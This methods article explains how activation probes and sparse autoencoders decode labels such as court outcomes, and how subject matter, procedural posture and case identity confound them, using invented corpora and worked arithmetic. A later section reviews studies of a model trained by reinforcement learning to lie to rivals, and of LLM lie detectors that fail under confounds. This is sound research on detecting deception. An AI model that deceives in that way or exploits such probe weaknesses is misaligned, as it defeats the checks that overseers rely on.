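# Separating content from topic, procedural posture and case identity when decoding labels from language-model activations

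## Decoding a label from activations, and what else the text carries

For each word or word fragment in a document, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small, separate classifier, called a probe, on these activations to predict a label of the document, such as whether a statement is true or who won a lawsuit. If the probe predicts the label well for documents it was not trained on, the activations must contain some information that correlates with the label. Identifying that information is harder, because documents with the same label usually have other things in common, and the probe can use any of them.

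Suppose that in a collection of court opinions, employees win most of their discrimination suits, while people who challenge police searches lose most of theirs. A probe could predict the winners fairly well by detecting the vocabulary of employment law, without using the judges' reasoning. Subject matter is then a confound, meaning a property that correlates with the label in the collection and that a probe can use in place of the property of interest. The stage of the litigation and the identity of the case can also be confounds.

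### From a text to one vector

A model first divides a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds to that vector in turn. Attention blocks add information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks add the result of a computation on the token's own vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. For a given token and layer, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all blocks up to and including that layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). The vector has 2,304 numbers for the Gemma model and 4,096 for the Llama model in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026).

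The researcher has to choose which layer to decode from. Sadeghi and Becker used one slightly before the middle of each model, and a sweep over ten depths showed that other layers would have been hardly any better. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, a study of 26 fact patterns from trade-secret law, Zhang and Ashley (2026) sampled three layers, at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through.

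An opinion of 5,000 tokens gives 5,000 vectors at every layer. Pooling reduces these to the single vector that a simple probe needs. A common choice is to keep only the last token's vector. Information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last vector is the only one that can depend on the whole text. Another choice is to average over the tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, and that taking the maximum of each coordinate preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers.

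*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of pooling activations on 17 concepts in three models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the plain average scored 0.770 and the last token 0.764. The first token scored 0.502, because that position holds a start marker with no content from the passage. Court opinions are much longer and usually end by announcing the result, so a probe on the last token of an unedited opinion uses an activation right next to the stated result.

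Researchers who average activations across tokens often leave out the first token, as Zhang and Ashley do. One reason is that some models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, which can outweigh all the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, but 3% once they excluded the first position. Excluding it does not work for every model, since in Qwen-2.5-7B a single direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance.

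### Probes, directions and scores

A linear probe multiplies each number in the pooled vector h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Training, usually by logistic regression, sets the weights w and the constant b so that texts with the label score high and texts without it score low. The language model stays fixed. Since w is a vector of the same length as h, people also call the probe a direction in activation space.

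With a linear probe, scoring every token and then averaging the scores gives the same number as averaging the activation vectors and then scoring the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes the linear probe in the first form. Because the two are equal, the score of a long document can be broken down into the contributions of its tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the token scores to draw heatmaps over the text.

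There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Take the average vector of the texts with the label, μ₁, and subtract the average vector of the texts without it, μ₀:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the difference-in-means direction, and a text's score is its projection onto it. The method ignores how much the texts within each class vary. A related direction, the Fisher discriminant, corrects for this by giving less weight to directions along which texts of the same class differ widely. The simple version still performed well in Agarwal's comparison, averaging 0.737 against 0.731 for logistic regression. But Δμ includes every average difference between the two groups of texts, even those the researcher did not have in mind. Trained probes have the same weakness. Sadeghi and Becker observe that a direction can predict a concept well by exploiting variation that only correlates with it.

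The scores above are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that a random text with the label scores higher than a random text without it, with a tie counted as half. Suppose a probe gives two winning opinions the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three losing ones 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The winner scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a winner and a loser, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off between "win" and "loss", on how common wins are, or on why the winners score higher.

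In Agarwal's results, six of the 17 concepts had an AUC above 0.90 with nearly every kind of pooling. For five of the six, the texts with the concept came from one source and the texts without it from another. The positive examples of "bureaucratic" language, for instance, came from a collection of legislative bills and the negative ones from Yelp reviews, and the AUC was about 0.94. A probe could reach that figure by telling bills from restaurant reviews. For concepts such as hedging and causation, the negative examples were the same passages with the hedges or causal connectives removed, and the AUC was about 0.4, slightly worse than chance. Agarwal concludes that the models do not represent those concepts well at the chosen layer, which may be right. But the high scores on the other five do not show that the models represent those concepts, because the comparisons do not separate each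 concept from the other differences between its two sources.

### Sparse autoencoders and small readouts

A single coordinate of an activation vector is rarely about one thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, it has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

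f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector at one token, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f is the activation strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore each active feature's strength times its direction, all added together with a constant. Training minimises

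‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

so that x̂ comes close to x while the total activation stays small. Other SAEs get their sparsity by keeping only the k strongest features at each token. Delisle and Tan set k to 64.

Few researchers need to train their own SAE. Google, for example, has released SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes them. An SAE works token by token, so its output also needs pooling. Zhang and Ashley average each feature over the passage, while Dugan and colleagues take its maximum. The choice matters a lot for a feature that is active only on the words "we reverse", because its average falls towards zero as the opinion gets longer, while its maximum stays high.

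A readout is a classifier fitted to one or a few selected features. Zhang and Ashley build theirs by computing each feature's AUC on the training passages, ranking the features by how far that AUC is from 0.5 in either direction, keeping the top one or the top five, and fitting a new classifier to those alone. A five-feature readout is attractive because a person can look at all five. But the features are selected only for how well they separate the two classes, so a feature for the subject of employment law could easily rank first.

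The features an SAE learns also depend partly on its random starting point. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same model from different random starts and found that between 44% and 68% of the features had a close match in another run. A finding about feature 790 in one SAE may therefore not hold for any feature in another.

### What an opinion carries

An opinion is the text in which a court explains its decision. The following one is invented.

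> Dana Orlov worked for eleven years as a dispatcher at Fenwick Freight. She sued under Title VII, alleging that Fenwick denied her a promotion because she is a woman. The district court granted summary judgment to Fenwick, and Orlov appeals. We review that ruling de novo. Fenwick says that Orlov lacked supervisory experience, but the man it promoted had none either. A jury could find that the stated reason was a pretext. We reverse and remand.

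The case is the dispute between Orlov and Fenwick. One case can produce several opinions, such as those of the trial court, the court of appeals and a dissenting judge. The issue is the legal question, here employment discrimination under Title VII, the federal statute that forbids it. The procedural posture is how the case reached the court and at what stage. Orlov's case arrived on appeal from summary judgment, a ruling that one side wins without a trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other. "De novo" means that the appeals court decides the question afresh. The disposition is what the court does with the lower court's decision. Here it reverses that decision and sends the case back.

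If the label is "the claimant wins", this opinion counts as a win, although Orlov has won only the appeal and still faces a trial. "We reverse" also means that she won only because she was the one who appealed. If a jury had found for her and Fenwick had appealed, it would have meant that she lost.

Different words in the opinion carry different kinds of information, and SAE features fall into four kinds accordingly.

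| Kind of feature | What its activation follows | Words in the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Content feature | The property that the label should name, in texts with the same issue and posture and across many cases | "yet the man it promoted had none" |
| Topic feature | Subject matter; it predicts the label only because the win rate differs between subjects | "Title VII", "promotion", "because she is a woman" |
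| Posture feature | The procedural stage, or the wording typical of that stage | "granted summary judgment", "de novo" |
| Case feature | One case or a few, through names, facts or repeated passages | "Orlov", "Fenwick Freight", "dispatcher" |

The table omits the last sentence because it states the result. A probe that relies on that sentence reads the answer from the text, a problem known as label leakage.

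Some of the other words are hard to classify. A finding of "pretext" helps the employee, but judges in discrimination cases also use the word when they rule for the employer ("Orlov offers no evidence of pretext"), so a feature that is active on every mention of it is a topic feature rather than a content feature. "A jury could find" is part of the court's reasoning, but it is also stock wording in appeals from summary judgment. A feature's kind therefore depends on how its activation varies over many opinions, and can't be determined from the words in one.

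### An illustrative corpus

For example, an invented corpus of 1,000 court opinions has the label "the claimant wins". In the employment cases, the claimant is the employee. In the search-and-seizure cases, the claimant is the person who says the police searched or seized unlawfully, often a criminal defendant who wants the court to exclude the evidence.

| Issue | Opinions | Claimant wins | Claimant loses | Win rate |
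|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and seizure | 600 | 120 | 480 | 20% |
| Employment discrimination | 400 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 640 | 36% |

The figures are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not estimates for real courts. The gap between the two win rates matters because any direction that separates the two subjects will also separate winners from losers to some extent. Two thirds of the winning opinions are about employment, and three quarters of the losing ones are about searches.

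### What a separation would allow a reader to claim

Suppose a feature still ranks winning opinions above losing ones when a researcher compares only employment opinions on appeal from summary judgment, using cases that played no part in selecting the feature. A reader could then claim that the activations carry information about the outcome beyond what the issue, the posture and the identity of the training cases supply. The judge, the court or the year might still explain the ranking if nobody recorded them.

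It would also be a claim about what the activations contain, not about what the model does with them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this difference on a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked SAE features once by their alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's own answer of "True" or "False" responded to them. The top 200 features in each ranking shared only 22. When they removed features from the activations, up to 27% of the model's answers changed for features from both rankings, 6% for features that ranked highly only by alignment with the probe, and 1% for random features. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. The experiment covers one main probe in one model.

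Sadeghi and Becker reached a compatible result with a different method. They looked for the direction that best detects a concept and the direction that best changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This kind of evidence is not yet available for legal concepts. Zhang and Ashley list suppressing or amplifying a selected feature, to see whether the model's outputs change, as future work.

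## How subject matter, posture and case identity produce a false signal

In the illustrative corpus, winning and losing opinions differ in subject as well as outcome, so the difference-in-means direction includes both differences. A simple model of the activations shows how much each contributes.

### What the difference in means contains

Suppose the pooled vector of an opinion is the sum of an average vector for its issue, a content vector c that is present only when the claimant wins, and random variation that averages out over many opinions:

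h = m_issue + y·c + noise

Here y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let m_E and m_S be the issue vectors for employment and search opinions, p₁ the share of employment opinions among the wins, and p₀ their share among the losses. The averages of the two classes are then

μ₁ = c + p₁·m_E + (1 − p₁)·m_S  
μ₀ = p₀·m_E + (1 − p₀)·m_S

and subtracting the second from the first gives

Δμ = c + (p₁ − p₀)(m_E − m_S)

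The last bracket is the topic gap, g. In the corpus, p₁ is 240/360, or 2/3, and p₀ is 160/640, or 1/4, so the direction includes 5/12 of the topic gap.

How much this matters depends on the length of the topic gap g. Suppose c has length 1 and g has length 6, at right angles to c. The topic part of Δμ then has length 5/12 × 6 = 2.5, and Δμ has length √(1 + 6.25), or about 2.69. The cosine between Δμ and c is 1/2.69, or about 0.37, while the cosine between Δμ and g is about 0.93 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

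The effect on the scores is larger still. Changing a loss into a win, with the issue fixed, raises an opinion's projection onto Δμ by c · Δμ = 1. Changing the issue from searches to employment, with the outcome fixed, raises it by g · Δμ = 5/12 × 36 = 15. Apart from noise, an opinion in which an employee loses scores 14 points higher than one in which a defendant wins a search case. Even a slight imbalance has a large effect because the length of g affects both the direction Δμ and the position of the opinion being scored. If the shares of employment opinions differed by 1/36, less than three percentage points, Δμ would have a cosine of 0.99 with c, and a change of subject would still move the score as much as a change of outcome.

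Logistic regression can correct for part of this, much as the Fisher discriminant does, but nothing in its training objective makes it ignore the topic. The odds of winning are six times as high in the employment opinions (3 to 2) as in the search opinions (1 to 4), so a probe trained to predict winners as accurately as possible should use the topic.

A score can have a high AUC and still depend on a confound. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let T be 1 if a text has the property of interest and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the confound is present and 0 otherwise. The scores T and T + αN, with α between 0 and 1, both rank every positive text above every negative one, so both have an AUC of 1. But if the confound changes and the property does not, only the second score changes.

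Klein also measured the effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using averaged activations and 70 ordinary linear probes for each task, including difference-in-means directions. The confound matched the label in 90% of the training texts. Klein tested the probes on pairs of texts that differed only in the confound. One task was to predict whether a restaurant review praised the service, with the reviewer's opinion of the food as the confound. For probes statistically equivalent to the best one in AUC, rewriting only the part about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes in Qwen, and by 25% to 63% in Gemma. Another task was to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses'. On Qwen, 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to the best, and swapping the subject's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the distance between the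 occupations.

The training data caused most of this. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to sentiment. When Klein resampled the reviews so that first-person writing matched the label 90% of the time, adding or removing a first-person reference typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the distance between the classes. When the training data were balanced, the net effect mostly disappeared for first-person wording and for gender. It persisted in some of the restaurant probes because the directions for food and service had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so even a pure service direction responds to the food. The model above leaves out this overlap because it assumes g is orthogonal to c. The texts were short and a language model wrote many of the edits, so the percentages may not carry over to court opinions, but the formula applies to any corpus.

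### Why topic is so easy to decode

The lengths 6 and 1 are assumptions, but topic probably contributes more to a pooled vector than the reasoning does. An employment opinion mentions employers, promotions and supervisors throughout, while the passage that decides the case may be a few sentences long. Suppose that in an opinion of 5,000 tokens, the topic adds a component to 1,000 token vectors and the decisive reasoning adds one of the same size to 50. After averaging, the topic component is 20 times as long as the reasoning component.

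Keeping only the last token does not avoid the problem, because a text's subject helps a language model predict the next word at every position. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) tested how well a linear probe could predict a document's topic mixture from a language model's embedding of the document. The reference mixture came from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The last token worked best on some datasets and the average over tokens on others.

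SAE features might seem to offer a way out, since each is supposed to stand for something more specific. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that the features are better understood as topics. They start from a version of LDA for vectors. In LDA, a document is generated by repeatedly choosing a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. In their version, each choice of a topic adds a small vector in that topic's direction, and the document's vector D is the sum of these contributions plus noise. Under certain assumptions, the most probable topic strengths a for a given document are the ones that minimise

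‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

where the columns of W are the topic directions, σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the SAE training objective. The derivation assumes that each document receives very many small contributions, that contributions from one topic all point the same way, and that the topics' total strengths are independent of each other. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features need a further approximation.

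The derivation shows that an SAE is suitable for finding topics if document vectors are mixtures of topics. It does not show that the vectors contain only topics, and Girrbach and Akata note that such vectors also encode sentiment, length and style.

They tested the idea on five text collections: newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. For each collection, they trained an SAE with 3,072 features, estimated which words go with each feature, and merged the features into 50 to 500 topics. They then gave a language model five words from one topic plus an intruder, which it would find one time in six by guessing. With 50 topics, it found the intruder 54% of the time, compared with 45% for topics from the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%.

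These SAEs worked on one embedding per document, while the SAEs described earlier work on the activations of single tokens. A token-level feature can be much narrower than a topic, but averaging feature activations over an opinion makes them more like the features of a document-level SAE. Because the decoder is linear, the averaged activations reconstruct the average of the token vectors, in which the subject of the opinion is prominent.

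Two fact patterns in Zhang and Ashley's trade-secret passages favour the defendant for related reasons. In one, a competitor could have worked out the secret by reverse engineering, and in the other, the defendant did so. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same SAE feature was the best single predictor of both. Zhang and Ashley suggest that it responds to both possible and actual reverse engineering. Such a feature can still have a high AUC for actual reverse engineering, because passages where reverse engineering was merely possible are a small share of the negative examples. A classifier that used only words and word pairs also came close to a perfect AUC on the test passages, so familiar wording could also explain the result.

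### Posture and case identity

Procedural posture has a vocabulary of its own. A US appeals court reviews a summary judgment de novo, and its opinion will usually describe the evidence "in the light most favorable to the nonmoving party". It defers to a jury, and after a trial the same phrase tends to end with "the verdict". Posture also affects who wins, because appeals courts affirm more often than they reverse, which favours whichever side won in the court below. Suppose that the 400 employment opinions in the illustrative corpus divide like this:

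| Posture | Opinions | Employee wins | Employee loses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee appeals from summary judgment | 160 | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| Employer appeals from a jury verdict | 240 | 200 | 40 | 83% |

Verdict appeals make up 5/6 of the employees' wins and 1/4 of their losses. By the same derivation as before, the difference in means includes 7/12 of the gap between the two postures, even if the researcher uses only employment opinions. The probe can then use the standard of review to predict that the employee wins, without any information about the strength of the claim.

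Posture and issue also overlap. Many search-and-seizure disputes reach an appeals court after a trial judge has refused to exclude the evidence, so the phrase "motion to suppress" indicates both the issue and the posture. A feature active on that phrase could be an issue feature or a posture feature.

Case identity works differently because a single case supplies only a few opinions, and they often share a label. Suppose each case's names, places and facts add a vector with length 6 and a direction unrelated to the others. If a case supplies one of the n₁ winning opinions in the training data, its vector enters Δμ with weight 1/n₁, which raises the score of another opinion from that case by 36/n₁. With 360 winning opinions the increase is 0.1, which is small next to the 1 that c adds, but with 25 it is 1.44, so the names and facts affect the score more than the outcome does.

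Case features do not help the probe on new cases, so they inflate a test result only if the same case appears in both the training and the test data. Splitting the data by case prevents this, but it does not address passages that appear in several cases. Judges quote the same precedents at length, so a feature for one much-quoted paragraph can be active in dozens of disputes.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a similar difficulty outside law. It used probes to predict, from the activations of five language models, which concept each model had been trained to conceal. The probes succeeded even on text unrelated to the concept. However, the cross-validation could put activations from the same model in both the training and test data, so the paper acknowledges that the probes may have identified the individual models. A model's stable signature would then let a probe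 predict the label without detecting the concept, as the names and facts of a case can in legal data.

### Five constitutional principles in 49 cases

A 2026 study of 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases, including *Roe v. Wade* and *Brown v. Board of Education*, shows how these problems arise with real opinions. It examined whether language models represent five legal principles: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, read each majority opinion and scored from 0 to 1 how much each principle drove the decision. A second model reviewed the scores, and the researcher checked some by hand.

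Each model received a prompt with the facts of a case, the legal question, a note naming the five principles, and a request to say how the court should rule and which principles should guide it, but not the court's opinion. The models came from several families and had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The study compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. At each layer, a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) predicted the five scores from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The study used five-fold cross-validation to measure the share of the variance that the regression explained, testing on each fifth of the cases in turn after fitting the regression to the rest.

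In most families, activations from the instruction-trained models explained some of the variance, but those from the base models did not. Later layers did better than earlier ones. With 49 cases and thousands of activations per case, a regression can easily find patterns in noise, so the researcher refitted it after shuffling the scores among the cases. For the instruction-trained models, the original regression beat the shuffled ones more than 99% of the time, except with Qwen 2.5 32B, whose result was indistinguishable from noise.

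The principles nearly coincide with subject matter. A decision driven by free expression is usually about someone who spoke, published or protested, and one driven by federalism is usually about a dispute over the powers of a state. Distinguishing a principle from its usual subject would require cases that pair the subject with a different principle, such as a dispute over a newspaper that the court decided on due process. A set of 49 landmark cases, selected partly for how well they represent the five principles, is unlikely to contain many such cases.

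Shuffling cannot settle this, because it breaks every link between the activations and the scores, including the link through topic. In the illustrative corpus, shuffling the outcomes over all 1,000 opinions would leave employees with about 144 wins out of 400 instead of 240. A probe that recognised only employment law would easily beat the shuffled versions. The test rules out chance, which was a concern with so few cases. To test for topic, the researcher would have to shuffle only among cases on the same subject.

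The prompt lists the same five principles for every case, so the list alone cannot reveal which ones apply, but the prompt also asks the model to match the facts to those names. An instruction-trained model may have begun to do so by the last token before its answer, which could explain the gap between the two kinds of model even if both represent the cases equally well. Because the cases are famous, a model may also recognise *Roe v. Wade* from its facts and recall what people have written about it. Splitting by case would not prevent this, because the knowledge comes from the language model's training, not the probe's.

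The study has evidence against the simplest explanation, that the probes detect keywords. The researcher split Gemma 2 27B's activations into the contributions of individual components and measured how each contribution along the probe's direction correlated with the scores. Eight of the ten most strongly correlated components were attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and removing the early layers' contributions made almost no difference. The most strongly correlated heads mostly did not attend to words such as "speech", "press" or "censor". They attended slightly more to general legal terms, and most of all to words in neither group.

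This makes a detector for a short list of words unlikely and suggests that the model combines information from across the text, but a topic can be inferred the same way. For example, "leaflets", "permit" and "sidewalk" suggest a free-speech case without any of the listed keywords. Attention to an ordinary word also doesn't show what information the head takes from it, because by the later layers that word's vector includes information from earlier words. Some of the correlation may also come from fitting the probe's direction to the scores.

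The researcher also added a principle's direction to Gemma 2 27B's activations, at a tenth of their usual size. The principle newly appeared in the model's answer in 11 of 25 cases and dropped in rank in four. Subtracting the direction removed the principle in five cases but made it more prominent in seven. Copying activations from the instruction-trained model into the base model clearly restored the expected answers only in Gemma 2 27B. These results indicate that the directions have some influence on the output, but a direction that represents speech as a topic could also lead a model to mention free expression.

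### When the label and the confound coincide

In the illustrative corpus, employees lose in 160 opinions and people who challenge searches win in 120. These 280 opinions make it possible to tell outcome from topic. Without them, every employment opinion would be a win and every search opinion a loss, p₁ − p₀ would be 1, and the difference in means would be c + g. No analysis of those opinions could then establish how much of the direction belongs to the outcome, because adding any vector to c and subtracting it from g would leave both class averages unchanged. There would be no pairs with the same issue and different outcomes, and removing the topic would also remove the label.

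In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term perfect aliasing for two labels that always match in the training data, and studies it with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always the same, so training a probe on ally trials to detect the truth produces the same probe as training it to detect the prescribed answer. With a rival, the two labels are always opposites, so if the probe's AUC for the truth is a, its AUC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

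Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave every rival a false answer. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The gain may not come entirely from separating the true answer from the model's answer, because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples and Jayabahu did not compare the probes with equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit being decoded, so the probe could be reading a retained copy of it. In a harder version, a model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes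 simple copying less likely.

A probe can still work when its training data is perfectly aliased. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. One cannot tell from the training data whether a probe will work on rival trials. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, comparing a probe retrained for each variant with one trained once and kept fixed. On one variant, both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

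Court opinions can produce the same situation. If a corpus contains only appeals by claimants, and each ends in a plain affirmance or reversal, the labels "the claimant wins" and "the court reverses" always match, whereas in appeals by defendants they are opposites. A probe trained on claimants' appeals could therefore score near 1 or near 0 on defendants' appeals, depending on which label it learned, and testing it on more claimants' appeals would not reveal the difference.

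von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same kind of coincidence in their own test data and built a second version to remove it. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models. Half were true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants. The other half were false answers to the same questions, given in the role of one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Since only the characters gave false answers, the instruction that set up the role was enough to predict the label perfectly. In the second version, both the true and the false answer follow the character's instruction.

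They also built three tests in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so a false answer becomes more probable. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. The table gives AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

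| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
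| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes look adequate on the original prompts but fall below chance when the prompt no longer reveals the answer. The second version of the data is a harsh test because a true answer under a flat-earther's instruction is both improbable and contrary to the instruction. This reverses the two confounds instead of just removing them, so a probe that relies on them will rank false answers above true ones.

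The fourth probe is the most instructive for legal work. In its training data, true and false replies follow the same prompt, so the prompt could not serve as a shortcut, and its AUC barely changes when the test prompts become equal. Yet it has the lowest compliance score in the table. Controlling for one confound did not control for another, just as a comparison within employment law does not control for procedural posture.

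The last probe, von Klinski and colleagues' own, is trained on data that include questions the model is told to answer wrongly, which separates truth from both compliance and likelihood. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three tests are no surprise, since they designed the training data to remove those confounds. Its 0.976 on the character prompts is stronger evidence, because it was not trained on such characters. Other confounds probably remain unidentified, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when the true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

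## Preparing the corpus: what to record, what to remove and how to split

Several of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct, mostly before anyone trains a probe. The first step is to define the property that the label should name, because whether a variable is a confound depends on that property.

### What the label should name

A label such as "the claimant wins" has to distinguish winning an appeal from winning the lawsuit, since Orlov has so far won only an appeal. The annotation guidelines in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of the UK Employment Tribunal, add a category to "win" and "lose" for claims that the tribunal allows to proceed, postpones or transfers. Under those guidelines, Orlov's appeal would probably not count as a win.

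Once the property is clear, a causal diagram helps to decide which variables to record. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
court, year  →  judge
issue, strength of the claim  →  posture
issue, posture, judge, court, year, strength of the claim  →  outcome
all of the above, including the outcome  →  text  →  activations
```

The label records the outcome. A probe for the court's reasoning should pick up the traces that the strength of the claim and the outcome leave in the text. But the issue in the case also affects both the outcome and the text, so the two would be correlated even if the reasoning left no trace. The judge, the court and the year can also create such a correlation. *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases* (Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues, 2017) shows how visible some of these variables are in the wording. A linear classifier on words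 predicted the area of law with an F1 score of 90% (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100%) and the period of the ruling with 75.9%.

Judges are a less obvious confound. A judge who often rules for employees may also have a recognisable style, which a probe could use to predict the outcome. This could happen even though the assignment of judges to cases is close to random within one circuit (a regional federal appeals court) and one year, which makes the judge nearly unrelated to the issue. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. The best models trained on a single judge's rulings reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for a model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings by many judges. The gap may overstate the influence of a typical judge, because a judge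 who nearly always rules the same way is easy to predict. The court matters as well, since children went to live with their mother in 59% of the rulings in Bourges and 74% in Montpellier.

For a three-judge panel, the corpus needs to record all three judges, not only the one who wrote the opinion, because a judge's votes can vary with the party of their colleagues. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, 2026) compared the votes of US appeals judges on different panels. Judges voted in line with their own party's ideology about 57% of the time when both colleagues were appointees of the same party, and 4.8 percentage points less often when both were appointees of the other party.

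### Posture as a confound and as content

Procedural posture is the hardest variable to classify. It could be treated as a confound because a probe can predict the winner from the standard of review alone, as in the illustrative corpus.

The argument against comparing only opinions with the same posture is that posture fixes the standard of review, which is part of the law that decides the case. On appeal from summary judgment, the court asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the employee. After a verdict in her favour, it asks whether the evidence was sufficient to support it. A court that upholds a verdict out of deference to the jury has given a legal reason for the result. If all the opinions have the same posture, that reason is much the same in each, and a feature that represents it can't separate winners from losers.

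The strength of a claim also partly determines its posture, because weak claims tend to end before trial. Controlling for a mediator, a variable that lies between a cause and its effect, removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. This mistake is called over-control.

Procedural posture is a confound if the claim is that a feature represents the court's assessment of the evidence. If the claim is instead that the activations carry the court's reasons for the outcome, deference to the jury is one of those reasons, and holding posture constant tests something narrower. Recording posture makes sense in either case, because researchers can then run the analysis with and without the posture codes.

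Judges write opinions after they know the outcome, and partly to justify it. Soh (2021), in *Causal Inference with Legal Texts*, warns that holding an opinion's text constant when estimating how some factor affects the outcome can introduce bias, because the text is itself an effect of the outcome. For the same reason, a probe on opinions may detect how judges describe a claim they have decided to uphold, rather than whether the facts favoured the claimant. Anyone who codes the issue by reading the opinion also knows who won, which could influence the code.

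Soh suggests using the parties' briefs or the lower court's judgment instead, since both exist before the appeal is decided. But issues can change on appeal, and the lower court had its own result to justify. Using briefs can also leave very few positive examples. The US Supreme Court granted fewer than 100 of the more than 10,000 petitions Soh collected asking it to hear a case.

### Where to find issue and posture codes

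Researchers rarely need to code everything themselves. Two long-established databases coded by people cover American courts, and in June 2026 Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec added a much larger one coded by a language model, Qwen3-235B.

| | Supreme Court Database (SCDB) | Songer Database | Comprehensive Court of Appeals Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Supreme Court decisions since 1946 | About 23,000 published appeals court opinions, 1925–2002 | About 440,000 published appeals court opinions, 1892–2025 |
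| Issue | Broad areas and over 200 finer codes; criminal cases by procedural question, such as *Miranda* rights | Eight broad areas and over 200 finer codes; criminal cases by offence, such as murder | Codes from both schemes |
| Posture | Source of the case; lower court's disposition | What the case was appealed from; threshold issues, such as standing (the right to bring the claim) | Follows the other two |

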